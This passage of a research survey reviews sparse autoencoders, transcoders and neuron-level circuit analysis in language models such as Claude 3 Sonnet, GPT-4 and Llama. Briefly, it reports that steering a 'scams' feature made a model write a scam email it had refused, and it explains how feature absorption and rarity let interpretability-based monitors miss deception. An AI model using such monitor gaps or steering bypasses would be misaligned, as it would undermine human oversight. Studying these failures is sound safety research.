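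The pictures that activate a unit most strongly are weak evidence, as the work on random directions had shown, and a method that groups similar activations can be expected to find groups of similar pictures. But the directions also did better than neurons on pictures with less extreme activations. A more serious problem is that Klindt and colleagues found a gap between directions and neurons even in an untrained network, so some of the advantage must come from the pictures themselves rather than from anything the network learned.

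Bricken and colleagues ran a similar control by training an SAE on their transformer with its weights shuffled. When a language model described the features and predicted their activations from the descriptions, the median score was higher for the shuffled network than for the real one. Many of the shuffled network's features responded to a single token, such as "file", which is trivial to describe. However, the human scores and the effects on output favoured the real network. An automated score based only on what activates a unit can therefore be high even if the unit is useless to the model.

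This matters for the results of Cunningham and colleagues, who relied mainly on such a score. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. The dictionary entries scored well above the stream's axes in the early layers, but the advantage shrank with depth and almost vanished in the last layer. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so its axes are a much weaker baseline than MLP neurons. The absolute scores were also modest. The first five entries in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

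Cunningham and colleagues' causal evidence is stronger. The model had to complete sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to", where the right answer is the other person mentioned earlier. They changed the model's answer by replacing the activations of dictionary entries with those from a sentence with a different name. They needed to replace fewer dictionary entries than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. They did not include single MLP neurons in this comparison.

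The tests also differed in whether they considered a unit's effect on the model's output. The scores used by Bills, Cunningham, Klindt and their colleagues depended only on the inputs that activate a unit. A neuron that responds to a confusing mixture of texts but always promotes the same kind of word would do badly on these scores. Jermyn did see the tokens that each unit promoted, and they counted for up to 3 of the 14 points. In a separate test, Claude used descriptions to judge which tokens a unit would promote, and was right 74% of the time for entries and 58% for neurons, when guessing would give 50%. But these effects are unusually easy to read in a one-layer model, because the MLP's output goes almost straight to the prediction, whereas most units in a deep model act through later layers.

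A description with a high automated score could also fail as a detector in ordinary text, because the scores came from samples that included many passages on which the unit was active. When Bricken and colleagues reweighted the samples to match how often each unit is active in ordinary text, the scores of many entries fell close to zero, while those of neurons changed less. They attributed this to rarity. When an entry is active on only one token in 100,000, even a few false alarms outweigh the correct detections, and the same problem arises in monitoring a model for a rare hazard.

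### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI showed that the method also works on much larger models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. The SAEs had dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. In each, fewer than 300 entries were active on a typical token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

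The best-known feature activated on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. When the researchers fixed the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model's replies identified it as the bridge.

They also found entries related to security holes and backdoors in code, bias, flattery, deception, power-seeking, and dangerous material such as instructions for making biological weapons. Some of these had the expected effect on behaviour. The model normally refused to write a scam email, but wrote one when the researchers raised the activation of an entry for scams.

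Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into the existence of these entries. A model trained on text about lying will probably represent lies in some way, whether or not it lies. An entry that responds to stories about deception may not be active when the model deceives someone. The researchers also acknowledged that the dictionaries were incomplete. Claude could name all the boroughs of London, but even the largest dictionary had entries for only about 60% of them. About 65% of that dictionary's entries were never active.

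"Scaling Monosemanticity" compared dictionary entries with neurons more fairly than the one-layer experiment could, because Claude 3 Sonnet had far more neurons. For 82% of the entries in the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier MLP layer had activations that correlated with the entry's by more than 0.3. Randomly chosen neurons also looked less interpretable than randomly chosen entries. This is good evidence that the SAE had not just rediscovered single neurons. But the researchers compared entries with neurons one at a time, so a few neurons together might still match an entry.

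In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained a top-*k* SAE with 16 million entries on activations from GPT-4. Only 7% of the entries were never active, so a large dictionary need not have the much higher share of inactive entries found in Claude's. But when they replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, GPT-4's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. Many entries also had no clear meaning, and OpenAI expected that fully describing such a model might take billions or trillions of entries. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) estimates that even for open models such as Llama 3.1, with 70 or 405 billion parameters, researchers could have to describe hundreds of millions or even billions of entries.

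## 2024 to 2026: what sparse dictionaries and straight directions fail to capture

Once sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had become the usual way to look for meaningful directions, researchers began to test them as strictly as they had tested neurons. Some of the faults they found come from how SAEs learn, and others from the assumption that a feature is one straight direction.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

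An SAE never rebuilds activations exactly. To express the error as lost performance, researchers run the model on the reconstruction and compute

loss recovered = (*L*_zero − *L*_SAE) / (*L*_zero − *L*_model)

*L*_model is the model's normal loss, *L*_SAE is its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations, and *L*_zero is its loss when zeros replace them. If these are 3, 3.16 and 11, the SAE recovers 98% of the gap between *L*_zero and *L*_model.

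Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 Small. The smallest dictionary, with 768 entries, recovered 91.5% of the loss, and the largest, with 98,304 entries, recovered 98.0%. The last doubling in size added only 0.2 percentage points. Even the 98% score overstates the quality of the reconstruction, because it is measured relative to the large increase in loss caused by zeroing the whole layer.

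The error is larger on some inputs than others. A dictionary of 1,536 entries had an entry for the phrase "make sure", while the dictionary of 768 had nothing similar. On text where that entry was active, the smaller SAE's squared error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, about twice the increase in the larger one. Leask and colleagues found the same pattern on average across 657 entries that had no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary. Part of the error therefore comes from whole features that the dictionary lacks, and someone who reads only the dictionary cannot notice them.

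### Splitting and absorption

Larger dictionaries also divide concepts that smaller ones keep together, as when one base64 entry became three. This is called feature splitting. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an SAE with one entry for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". In cases like this, a probe that reads both entries has an F1 score 0.05 to 0.1 higher than one that reads only the better entry. Splitting does little harm if the researcher finds all the entries.

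Splitting can also produce dictionary entries for combinations of concepts. Suppose a model represents "blue" and "square" as perpendicular directions of length 1. An SAE with a separate entry for each concept reconstructs a blue square with two activations of 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2. An SAE with a single "blue square" entry reconstructs it equally well with one activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. With three colours and three shapes, a large enough dictionary may therefore learn the nine combinations instead of the six basic concepts.

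Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 entries. It split the "Albert Einstein" entry into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. When a language model was given only the descriptions of an entry's parts, it picked the right entry out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. Still, small dictionaries miss features and large ones contain combinations, so there is no obvious size that would make the entries the model's basic units.

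Feature absorption is harder to notice. It occurs when one concept implies another, as the word "short" implies "starts with S". Let the first coordinate of a layer stand for "starts with S" and the second for "short", and compare two dictionaries with two entries each:

| Token | Activation vector | Clean dictionary | Penalty | Absorbing dictionary | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sun" | (1, 0) | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
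| "short" | (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

Entry 1 writes the direction (1, 0) in both dictionaries. Entry 2 writes (0, 1) in the clean dictionary and (0.71, 0.71) in the absorbing one, where it supplies the "starts with S" part by itself. Both dictionaries rebuild both tokens perfectly, but the absorbing one has the lower penalty. Its entry 1 looks like a detector for words starting with S but stays inactive on "short".

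Chanin and colleagues produced this in a toy experiment with four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made one feature, present on 5% of inputs, occur only alongside another, present on 25%. The entry for the more common feature stopped responding whenever the rarer one was present, so it missed a fifth of the common feature's occurrences.

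In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, one dictionary entry detected tokens starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short", although the model could spell the word. A separate "short" entry was active instead. The "starts with S" component of its direction was only about a fifth as large as the main entry's, but its activation was about five times as strong. Ablating the "short" entry badly damaged the model's ability to name the word's first letter, but had almost no effect after researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the entry's direction.

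They tested hundreds of SAEs and found absorption in every one. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries, so enlarging a dictionary to reduce reconstruction error makes absorption worse. Absorption could also cause a monitor to miss cases. If a dictionary had entries for both "deception" and "forged invoices", the "deception" entry might be inactive on deception that involves forged invoices, and the texts that activate it most would not reveal the gap.

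### Different seeds, different dictionaries

If an SAE found the features a model uses, retraining it from a different random start should give roughly the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by pairing each entry of one SAE with an entry of another so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They counted an entry as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. Two SAEs trained on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M shared 42% of their 32,768 entries. Two trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 entries each, shared 30%.

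Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of entries unique to one dictionary. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the entries in a typical dictionary still appeared in none of the others. Many of these entries had good descriptions, so a clear meaning does not show that another SAE would learn the same entry.

Earlier studies found more agreement between seeds. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust across two seeds, and Paulo and Belrose cite earlier work on GPT-2 in which SAEs shared more than 90% of their entries. They note that those dictionaries were smaller and used ReLU with a sparsity penalty, a design they also found more stable than the newer top-*k*. The percentage of shared entries therefore depends heavily on the type of SAE.

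Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 top-*k* SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries. When only the decoder directions had to match, an entry had on average about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. Most entries reappeared either almost always or almost never. The unstable entries mattered much less to the model. Removing them changed its predictions only modestly, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable entries as stable ones to allow for their lower activity. Descriptions of unstable entries were also more likely to mention word fragments (39%, against 11% for stable ones).

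The unstable entries jointly covered a similar space from run to run, so they were not simply noise. When several features lie in one plane, many different pairs of axes can describe that plane. Two SAEs can therefore learn different entries and still rebuild the activations about equally well, so the problem of choosing axes recurs inside the dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues partly fixed this by pooling the entries of several SAEs, removing near-duplicates, and building a new dictionary from the entries that reappeared most often. After some further training, the new dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE.

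Choosing entries for stability tends to discard rare ones, which is a drawback for someone looking for rare hazards. The unstable entries were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, and the stable ones on 0.44%. Stability also can't be judged from how well an SAE performs, because good functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026) presents this as its main conclusion.

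### High scores from random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual scores reflect what a model has learned in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model then described 100 entries from each SAE and used each description to judge whether marked tokens activated the entry.

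In many settings, especially in the larger models, random and trained networks had similar scores. Several measures of reconstruction were similar too. The scores fell to about chance only when fresh random noise replaced the input at every token, so that a word no longer had a consistent representation.

A random transformer has learned nothing about language, but each word in its input still tends to produce a recognisable pattern of activations. Because most words are rare, these patterns have the kind of structure an SAE is designed to find. The dictionaries from random networks included entries for "trainers", "papers" and "tasks", which are easy to describe.

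Heap and colleagues caution that their result does not rule out SAEs finding more in trained models than in random ones, and one of their measurements suggests that they do. They computed how widely each dictionary entry's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew with depth, which is consistent with later layers representing more abstract things. In random models it was generally lower and did not grow in the same way. A high average score is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary has captured what the model learned in training, and researchers need to compare it with the score from a random network before they can interpret it.

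In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model and randomised part of the SAE instead. On Gemma 2 2B, these partly random dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The partly random dictionaries scored 0.69 against 0.72 when a probe read a few entries, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts.

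In one version, the "random" dictionary was only partly random. Each direction could move away from its random starting point as long as their cosine similarity stayed at or above 0.8. That allows a turn of up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with some other, useful direction. The encoder, which decides when an entry is active, could also learn freely. The near-tie is therefore a serious problem for the benchmarks, but it doesn't prove that the trained entries are meaningless.

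Their synthetic test is more damaging because the true directions were known. They built 100-dimensional activations out of 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the plain top-*k* design recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common. When all 3,200 were equally common, the top-*k* SAE recovered 99.9% of them, so failure isn't inevitable, but real features surely aren't equally common.

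### Probing and steering against simple baselines

Faulty dictionaries could still be useful. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs improve probes on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, ranging from spotting front-page headlines to recognising logical entailment. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 dictionary entries whose average activations differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier on them. They compared these classifiers with ordinary methods applied directly to the activations of Gemma 2 9B.

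An SAE computes its activations from the same vector that an ordinary probe reads, so it cannot add information and could help only by making the concept easier to learn. To test whether it does, the researchers compared all available methods on each task and kept the one that did best on validation data. With plenty of balanced examples, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance was slightly lower than when SAE probes were excluded.

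On average, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did not help when labels were scarce, although one would expect them to be more useful there, or when classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong. On eight tasks where the test examples differed in kind from the training examples, SAE probes often generalised worse than ordinary logistic regression. In one task, a probe trained to detect the phrase "living room" was tested on text whose language the researchers had changed. One of the probe's eight dictionary entries responded to scientific equipment, and keeping only the most relevant entry improved the score a little.

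Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested steering as well as detection, on two Gemma 2 models and sets of 500 concepts. A language model rated each steered reply from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept, whether it answered the instruction and whether it was fluent. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a reply that expressed the concept but made no sense would score 0. SAEs were not competitive at either task. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. For detection, one of the best methods was also among the simplest, subtracting the average activation vector of examples without the concept from the average of those with it.

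Some of the deficit came from the labels rather than the directions. AxBench took its concepts from existing descriptions of SAE entries, and if a description is wrong, steering with its entry will fail however good the direction is. When Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled examples to select and label the entries, SAEs performed almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters and was one of AxBench's reference methods. However, anyone who has labelled examples can also compute a direction from them without an SAE.

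These comparisons show that a direction chosen with labels usually beats one chosen for sparsity. They don't show that neurons are better, since the winning methods mostly read or write directions too. Kantamneni and colleagues do mention one direct comparison that favored neurons, in which Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) found SAE entries worse than neurons at separating geographic facts.

### Discovery, and newer designs

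Defenders of SAEs reply that SAEs are meant to discover concepts, while these tests measure how well they detect known ones. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, an SAE learns directions from unlabelled text, so it can reveal distinctions that nobody had thought to look for, as one did with base64.

I find this reply partly persuasive, but SAEs have to beat baselines at discovery too. Kantamneni and colleagues tried them on two discovery tasks, finding misleading correlations in datasets and identifying faulty labels. The SAEs did well at first, but simpler methods then achieved similar results. Discovery also suffers most from the bias towards common features that Korznikov and colleagues found. An SAE can reveal unexpected features, but its failure to find a rare feature is only weak evidence that the feature doesn't exist.

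Newer designs address some of these faults. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate activation threshold for each entry. Matryoshka SAEs are trained to reconstruct the activations from a small first part of the dictionary and then from progressively larger parts, which favours keeping general concepts in their own entries. End-to-end training optimises a dictionary to preserve the model's output when the reconstruction replaces the original activations, not just to match the activations. Yet JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs were among the designs that recovered only 7–9% of the synthetic directions.

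Transcoders change the task itself. Instead of rebuilding the vector it receives, a transcoder takes the input *h* of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output:

*z* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*h* + *b*ₑ)

MLP(*h*) ≈ *W*_d *z* + *b*_d

Training keeps *z* sparse, as in an SAE. Each entry reads one direction from the residual stream and writes another, as an MLP neuron does, so a transcoder in effect replaces the model's neurons with a larger set of artificial ones, few of which are active at a time. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, illustrates how this differs from an SAE in practice with the example of a layer that mainly processes word forms. A transcoder for that layer would mostly learn entries about word forms, while an SAE on the layer's input would have to represent everything in the input, including what the layer does not use. Grindrod adds that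 the two kinds of dictionary usually overlap considerably.

This makes transcoders better suited to tracing a computation. Cross-layer transcoders extend the idea by letting an entry write to several later layers. But a transcoder only approximates the layer, so it introduces its own error, and the preference for few active entries still encourages absorption.

### When a concept is a circle

Every method so far assumes that a feature is a straight direction and that moving further along it means more of the feature. Days of the week don't fit this well, because Sunday is as close to Monday as Tuesday is. Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that a cluster of SAE entries in GPT-2 reconstructs the days as a cycle. Leask and colleagues also describe this result.

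Suppose the seven days lie evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0):

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along Monday's direction | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| At right angles to it | 0 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.43 | −0.43 | −0.97 | −0.78 |

The first row alone can detect Monday, with a cut-off at 0.8. But it gives the same value to Tuesday and Sunday, to Wednesday and Saturday, and to Thursday and Friday. A tilted direction could give all seven days different values, but because the week repeats, moving one day ahead would raise the value for some days and lower it for others. The model can compute "tomorrow" by turning the circle 51 degrees, which takes both coordinates. Tuesday and Sunday, for example, share the value 0.62 in the first row, but the days after them have values of −0.22 and 1. Twelve months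 on a circle would pose the same problem.

Steering fails in a similar way. Adding Wednesday's direction to Monday gives (0.78, 0.97), which points exactly in Tuesday's direction but lies outside the circle. If twice as much is added, the result is still closer to Tuesday than to Wednesday. Getting Wednesday requires removing Monday as well. A single neuron has the same limitation because it is also one axis, though two neurons together could represent the circle.

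The days appear in order on the circle, which suggests that they are not seven separate features squeezed into two dimensions, like the five in the pentagon. If they were, detecting each day separately would be the right approach. Continuous concepts are even harder to explain that way. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) fed Llama 3.1 8B sentences that differed mainly in one such concept, and found curved arrangements for temperature, age and colour as well as for weekdays. When they moved activations gradually from one value to another, the model's answers changed smoothly, so the arrangement affects behaviour. They call the word "manifold", the mathematical term for such curved shapes, "partly convention" and "partly hope".

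An SAE can represent a curved shape cleanly in two ways. A few entries can span the space that contains it, as two axes span the plane of the circle, or each entry can respond to one stretch of the curve. Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs on Llama and found that they mixed the two. Rebuilding a shape took many more entries than the shape had dimensions, and the entries overlapped. For calendar years, some entries responded to the last digit, becoming active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade, and no single entry represented the year.

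This could also explain the dependence on random seeds, since a curve can be cut into overlapping pieces in many ways. Researchers may therefore have to interpret groups of entries. Bhalla and colleagues tried to find these groups without labels. Comparing the entries' directions did not work, because entries for different parts of one curve need not point the same way. Looking at which entries tend to be active together, or to exclude each other, worked better. This method recovered the groups for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as an unexpected one that tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. The researchers consider it an unreliable workaround, because many entries are part of more than one shape.

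## 2024 to 2026: language model circuits traced through neurons

Neurons are part of the model itself, unlike the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). From 2024, several teams began studying neurons again with better tools.

### A description for every neuron in Llama

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, a project at the research organisation Transluce, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) described all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model with 8 billion parameters. They adapted the method Bills and colleagues had used on GPT-2. For each neuron, they collected the web and chat passages that produced its highest activations and, separately, those that produced its most negative ones.

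A fine-tuned version of GPT-4o-mini then generated 25 candidate descriptions of each set. A second fine-tuned model used each candidate to predict the neuron's activation at every token of 25 other passages, 20 with extreme activations and five random. The team kept the candidate whose predictions correlated best with the real activations. Generating many candidates makes a good description more likely. For example, one neuron responds to the letters "ab" in fragments such as "stab" and "LAB". Of five sampled descriptions, the one that listed these fragments scored 0.86 and the other four scored 0.28 or less. The whole database cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

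For comparison, the best of four human annotators, who was also an author of the paper, described 100 random neurons and could revise each description after seeing its score. The automated descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55. The simulator had been trained on descriptions much like the automated ones, which might have raised their scores, so the team replaced it with an ordinary Llama model and repeated the test. The automated average fell to 0.38 and the human average to 0.34.

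By this measure, the automated descriptions are therefore about as good as an expert's. But the same descriptions scored 0.61 with one simulator and 0.38 with another, so we can't conclude from the higher score that Llama's neurons are clearer than GPT-2's, which had scored about 0.15. Most of the test passages also came from the extremes of each neuron's activation, a recurring weakness since the first top-image studies. Choi and colleagues found "bible" neurons that were active on text with no connection to the Bible.

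### Faithful and complete circuits

To learn what a model uses neurons for, and not only what activates them, Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of neurons that accounts for a behaviour. Their main test was subject-verb agreement, using a benchmark that Marks and colleagues had built to study circuits made of SAE entries. After "The parents", the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is", and after "The parent" it should do the reverse. Harder sentences put other words between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence types, the researchers used 300 pairs of sentences to find a circuit in Llama 3.1 8B and 40 other pairs to test it.

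They measured behaviour by *m*, the model's score (logit) for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one. To test a circuit *C*, they set every unit outside it to its average activation and measured *m* again. They also did the reverse, averaging out the circuit and keeping everything else. If *M* is the whole model and ∅ is the model with all the candidate units averaged out, then

faithfulness = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅))

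completeness = (*m*(*M* without *C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅))

with each *m* averaged over the test sentences. Suppose the whole model has an *m* of 5, which falls to 1 with every candidate unit averaged out. A circuit that reaches 4.8 alone has a faithfulness of 0.95. If the model without the circuit reaches 1.2, completeness is 0.05. The ideal values are 1 and 0, so despite its name, a low completeness score is good. It means that no backup outside the circuit can do the job.

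When the candidates are MLP neurons, the attention layers run as usual, so even a perfect score accounts only for what the MLP layers contribute to the choice of verb.

### Why earlier comparisons favoured SAEs

Earlier work on circuits also compared SAE entries with "neurons", but usually used that word for the coordinates of an MLP layer's output vector, which has no privileged basis. A single neuron's output can be spread across most of Llama's 4,096 residual-stream coordinates, so preserving its effect may take thousands of them. Each coordinate also carries the output of every other neuron in the layer. Arora and colleagues used the activations inside the MLP instead. This change alone made circuits of the same quality about 100 times smaller and closed most of the gap to SAEs.

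The rest of the gap came from the method of choosing units. Testing every possible circuit is impossible, so researchers estimate each unit's importance from gradients and keep the units with the highest scores. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in an activation, which can differ from the effect of a large one. Integrated Gradients, the usual remedy, averages the gradient over several steps between the unit's activations on the two sentences of a pair. This is slow, and the results are noisy in deep networks.

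Arora and colleagues used a method called RelP. It computes

importance = (*v*(*x*) − *v*(*x*′)) × ∂*m*/∂*v*

where *v*(*x*) is the unit's activation on the original sentence and *v*(*x*′) its activation on the sentence with the other number. The derivative comes from a simplified copy of the model in which the nonlinear parts are held at the values they have on this sentence. Attention patterns, normalisation factors and the curved part of Swish all become constants, and most of the network becomes linear.

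The exception is the product inside each gated neuron. In the gated neuron described earlier, a gate value of 3 and a linear input of 2 gave an activation of 5.7. Multiplying each of the product's two factors by its gradient gives 5.7 for each, so the neuron's inputs would get twice the credit they should. RelP corrects this by halving the gradient at each such product. The researchers used the simplified copy only to rank the units, and tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

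With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and neurons matched SAE entries in sparsity. RelP needed one backward pass, compared with ten for Integrated Gradients. On two Gemma 2 models, neurons again came close to SAEs, including SAEs with larger dictionaries.

The result corrects an unfair comparison, but small circuits aren't always easy to read. One of the most important neurons at the subject of "The secretaries near the cars" is in layer 19. Its automated descriptions include the Portuguese word "podem" for positive activations and "direct references to objects or concepts" for negative ones. Arora and colleagues saw that the negative activations fall on plural subjects such as "they" only after reading the passages themselves. The connections between neurons are even harder to read, because the best method needed about 100,000 of them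 among the 1,000 most important neurons to reach a faithfulness of 0.8.

Subject-verb agreement is also a test that favours neurons. It matters in nearly every sentence, and in the toy models of superposition, the most important features were the last to lose their dedicated neurons.

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also tried a task that depends less on grammar, asking Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer this one, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin without writing down the middle step. Lindsey and colleagues had traced this reasoning in another model in 2025 using cross-layer transcoders, and Arora and colleagues tested whether the same steps could be traced through neurons.

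For the Dallas question, RelP picked out 257 neurons. Using the descriptions by Choi and colleagues, the researchers chose 23 of these by hand and sorted them into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They multiplied the activations of one group at a time by a number between −4 and 4. For every group except "state", at least one multiplier changed the model's answer in a way that fitted the group's label. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state.

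Changing the activation of one layer 23 neuron in the "say a capital" group could, alone, switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", in most of the 50 questions. That is much stronger evidence for a single neuron than Huang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 XL, where no single swap changed an answer.

The group labels are less certain. The researchers selected the 23 neurons because their descriptions fitted the proposed explanation, and left 234 others out of the diagram. One "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron promotes words that end in "un". Steering shows that the chosen neurons affect the intended steps, but the model may also use many other neurons for those steps.

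### Twenty-eight neurons that add

Directions and neurons can also describe the same mechanism. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, which later layers convert to February. They had started from the circular arrangement of months and weekdays, which a model could instead use to answer the question by turning the circle halfway round.

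They first looked for directions, using distributed alignment search. This method learns a small set of perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix *R*, such that replacing only the part of the residual stream along those directions changes the model's answer in a predicted way:

*h*_new = *h* + *R*(*R*ᵀ*h*′ − *R*ᵀ*h*)

Here *h* is the residual stream on one prompt and *h*′ is the stream on another. Suppose the first prompt asks for two months after April and the second for six months after October. If *R* captures only the starting month, the swap should make the model answer December, two months after October.

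Just before the MLP in layer 18, such swaps worked almost every time. Just after it, swapping the starting month worked far less often, while swapping the answer worked every time, so the calculation evidently happens in that layer. To find out what the layer calculates, the researchers moved the part of the stream that carries the answer from one task to another. Inserting that part from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model say "February". Inserting it from "six months after August" into an addition prompt made the model say 14, or sometimes 114. When the model got a question about months wrong, the same test revealed the correct sum 63% of the time. For twenty months after October, for instance, the model could reach 30 and then fail to convert it to a month.

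The researchers then looked for the neurons responsible. For each of the 14,336 neurons in layer 18, they computed what share of its output vector's length lies within the learned directions for the sum:

share = ‖*R*ᵀ*d*‖ / ‖*d*‖

where *d* is the output vector. Only 28 neurons had a share above 0.4, a threshold the researchers chose by eye. Nearly all the neurons that passed the same test for months, weekdays or hours were among these 28. Ablating them, or ablating everything else in the layer's MLP, gave these accuracies:

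| Task | Unchanged model | Only the 28 kept in layer 18 | The 28 set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition (numbers up to 100) | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% |

Without the 28 neurons, accuracy was still well above chance on every task, so other parts of the model can partly perform these tasks. The drop from 94.6% to 86.4% occurred mostly on large numbers, which suggests that the threshold excluded a few neurons that help with them.

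The 28 neurons fall into six clusters. As the sum increases, each cluster's activations rise and fall with a fixed period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Each cluster writes to its own plane in the residual stream, where it represents the sum *n* as an angle of 360° × *n*/*T* for a period *T*. In the plane for period 10, the sums 12, 22 and 32 all have an angle of 72°. The plane for period 100 separates them, with 12 at about 43°, 22 at 79° and 32 at 115°. The long periods give the rough size of the sum, and the short ones make that estimate more precise. When the researchers removed only the two neurons with period 2, one for odd sums and one for even sums, the model gave more probability to answers that were off by one.

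For the longer periods, multiple neurons produce the angle together. Each adds its output vector, multiplied by its activation, and the sum points to the correct angle. Many of these neurons also use their gates to combine the starting hour with the number of hours to add. In one neuron, the gate responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the linear input responds when the number of hours to add is 1, 6, 11 and so on. The product of the two is large only when both conditions hold.

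The sum therefore can't be attributed to neurons or directions alone. Twenty-eight neurons do the calculation, but the sum can only be read from the planes they write to. The researchers needed the directions to pick out the neurons, and they needed the neurons to explain how the model fills in the planes.

Steering shows that these planes do not fully explain the model's answers. To change an answer by moving the angles, Feucht and colleagues had to make the signal ten times as strong as normal, and for some prompts even that largely failed. They also studied only one model and only questions that require adding forwards. Much of the team worked at the interpretability company Goodfire, whose account of the finding, *a geometric calculator*, relates the shared mechanism to the limited number of parameters a model has during training.

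### Searching for groups without choosing a task

In all these experiments, researchers chose the task first. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), Shilov, Fel and colleagues instead searched for groups of neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses together across 10 million prompts from web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts.

For each prompt, they scored every neuron at the last token by

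importance = |*h* × ∂log *p*/∂*h*|

where *h* is the neuron's activation and *p* is the probability of the model's most likely next token. They kept the top five neurons in each layer. As a check, they ranked the neurons of layer 18 by this score on the arithmetic tasks. The top 40 included 17 of Feucht and colleagues' 28 addition neurons and 14 of the 15 for weekdays.

Next, the researchers linked pairs of neurons that appeared together at least eight standard deviations more often than expected by chance. For example, two unrelated neurons that are each in the top five on 1% of 10 million prompts should appear together on about 1,000 prompts, with a standard deviation of about 32. Appearing together on 1,300 prompts would be more than nine standard deviations above that. The researchers then divided the neurons into communities with the Leiden algorithm, a standard way to find densely linked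 groups in a network. Because no single setting suits every group size, they ran it at six levels of detail and kept groups of up to 128 neurons.

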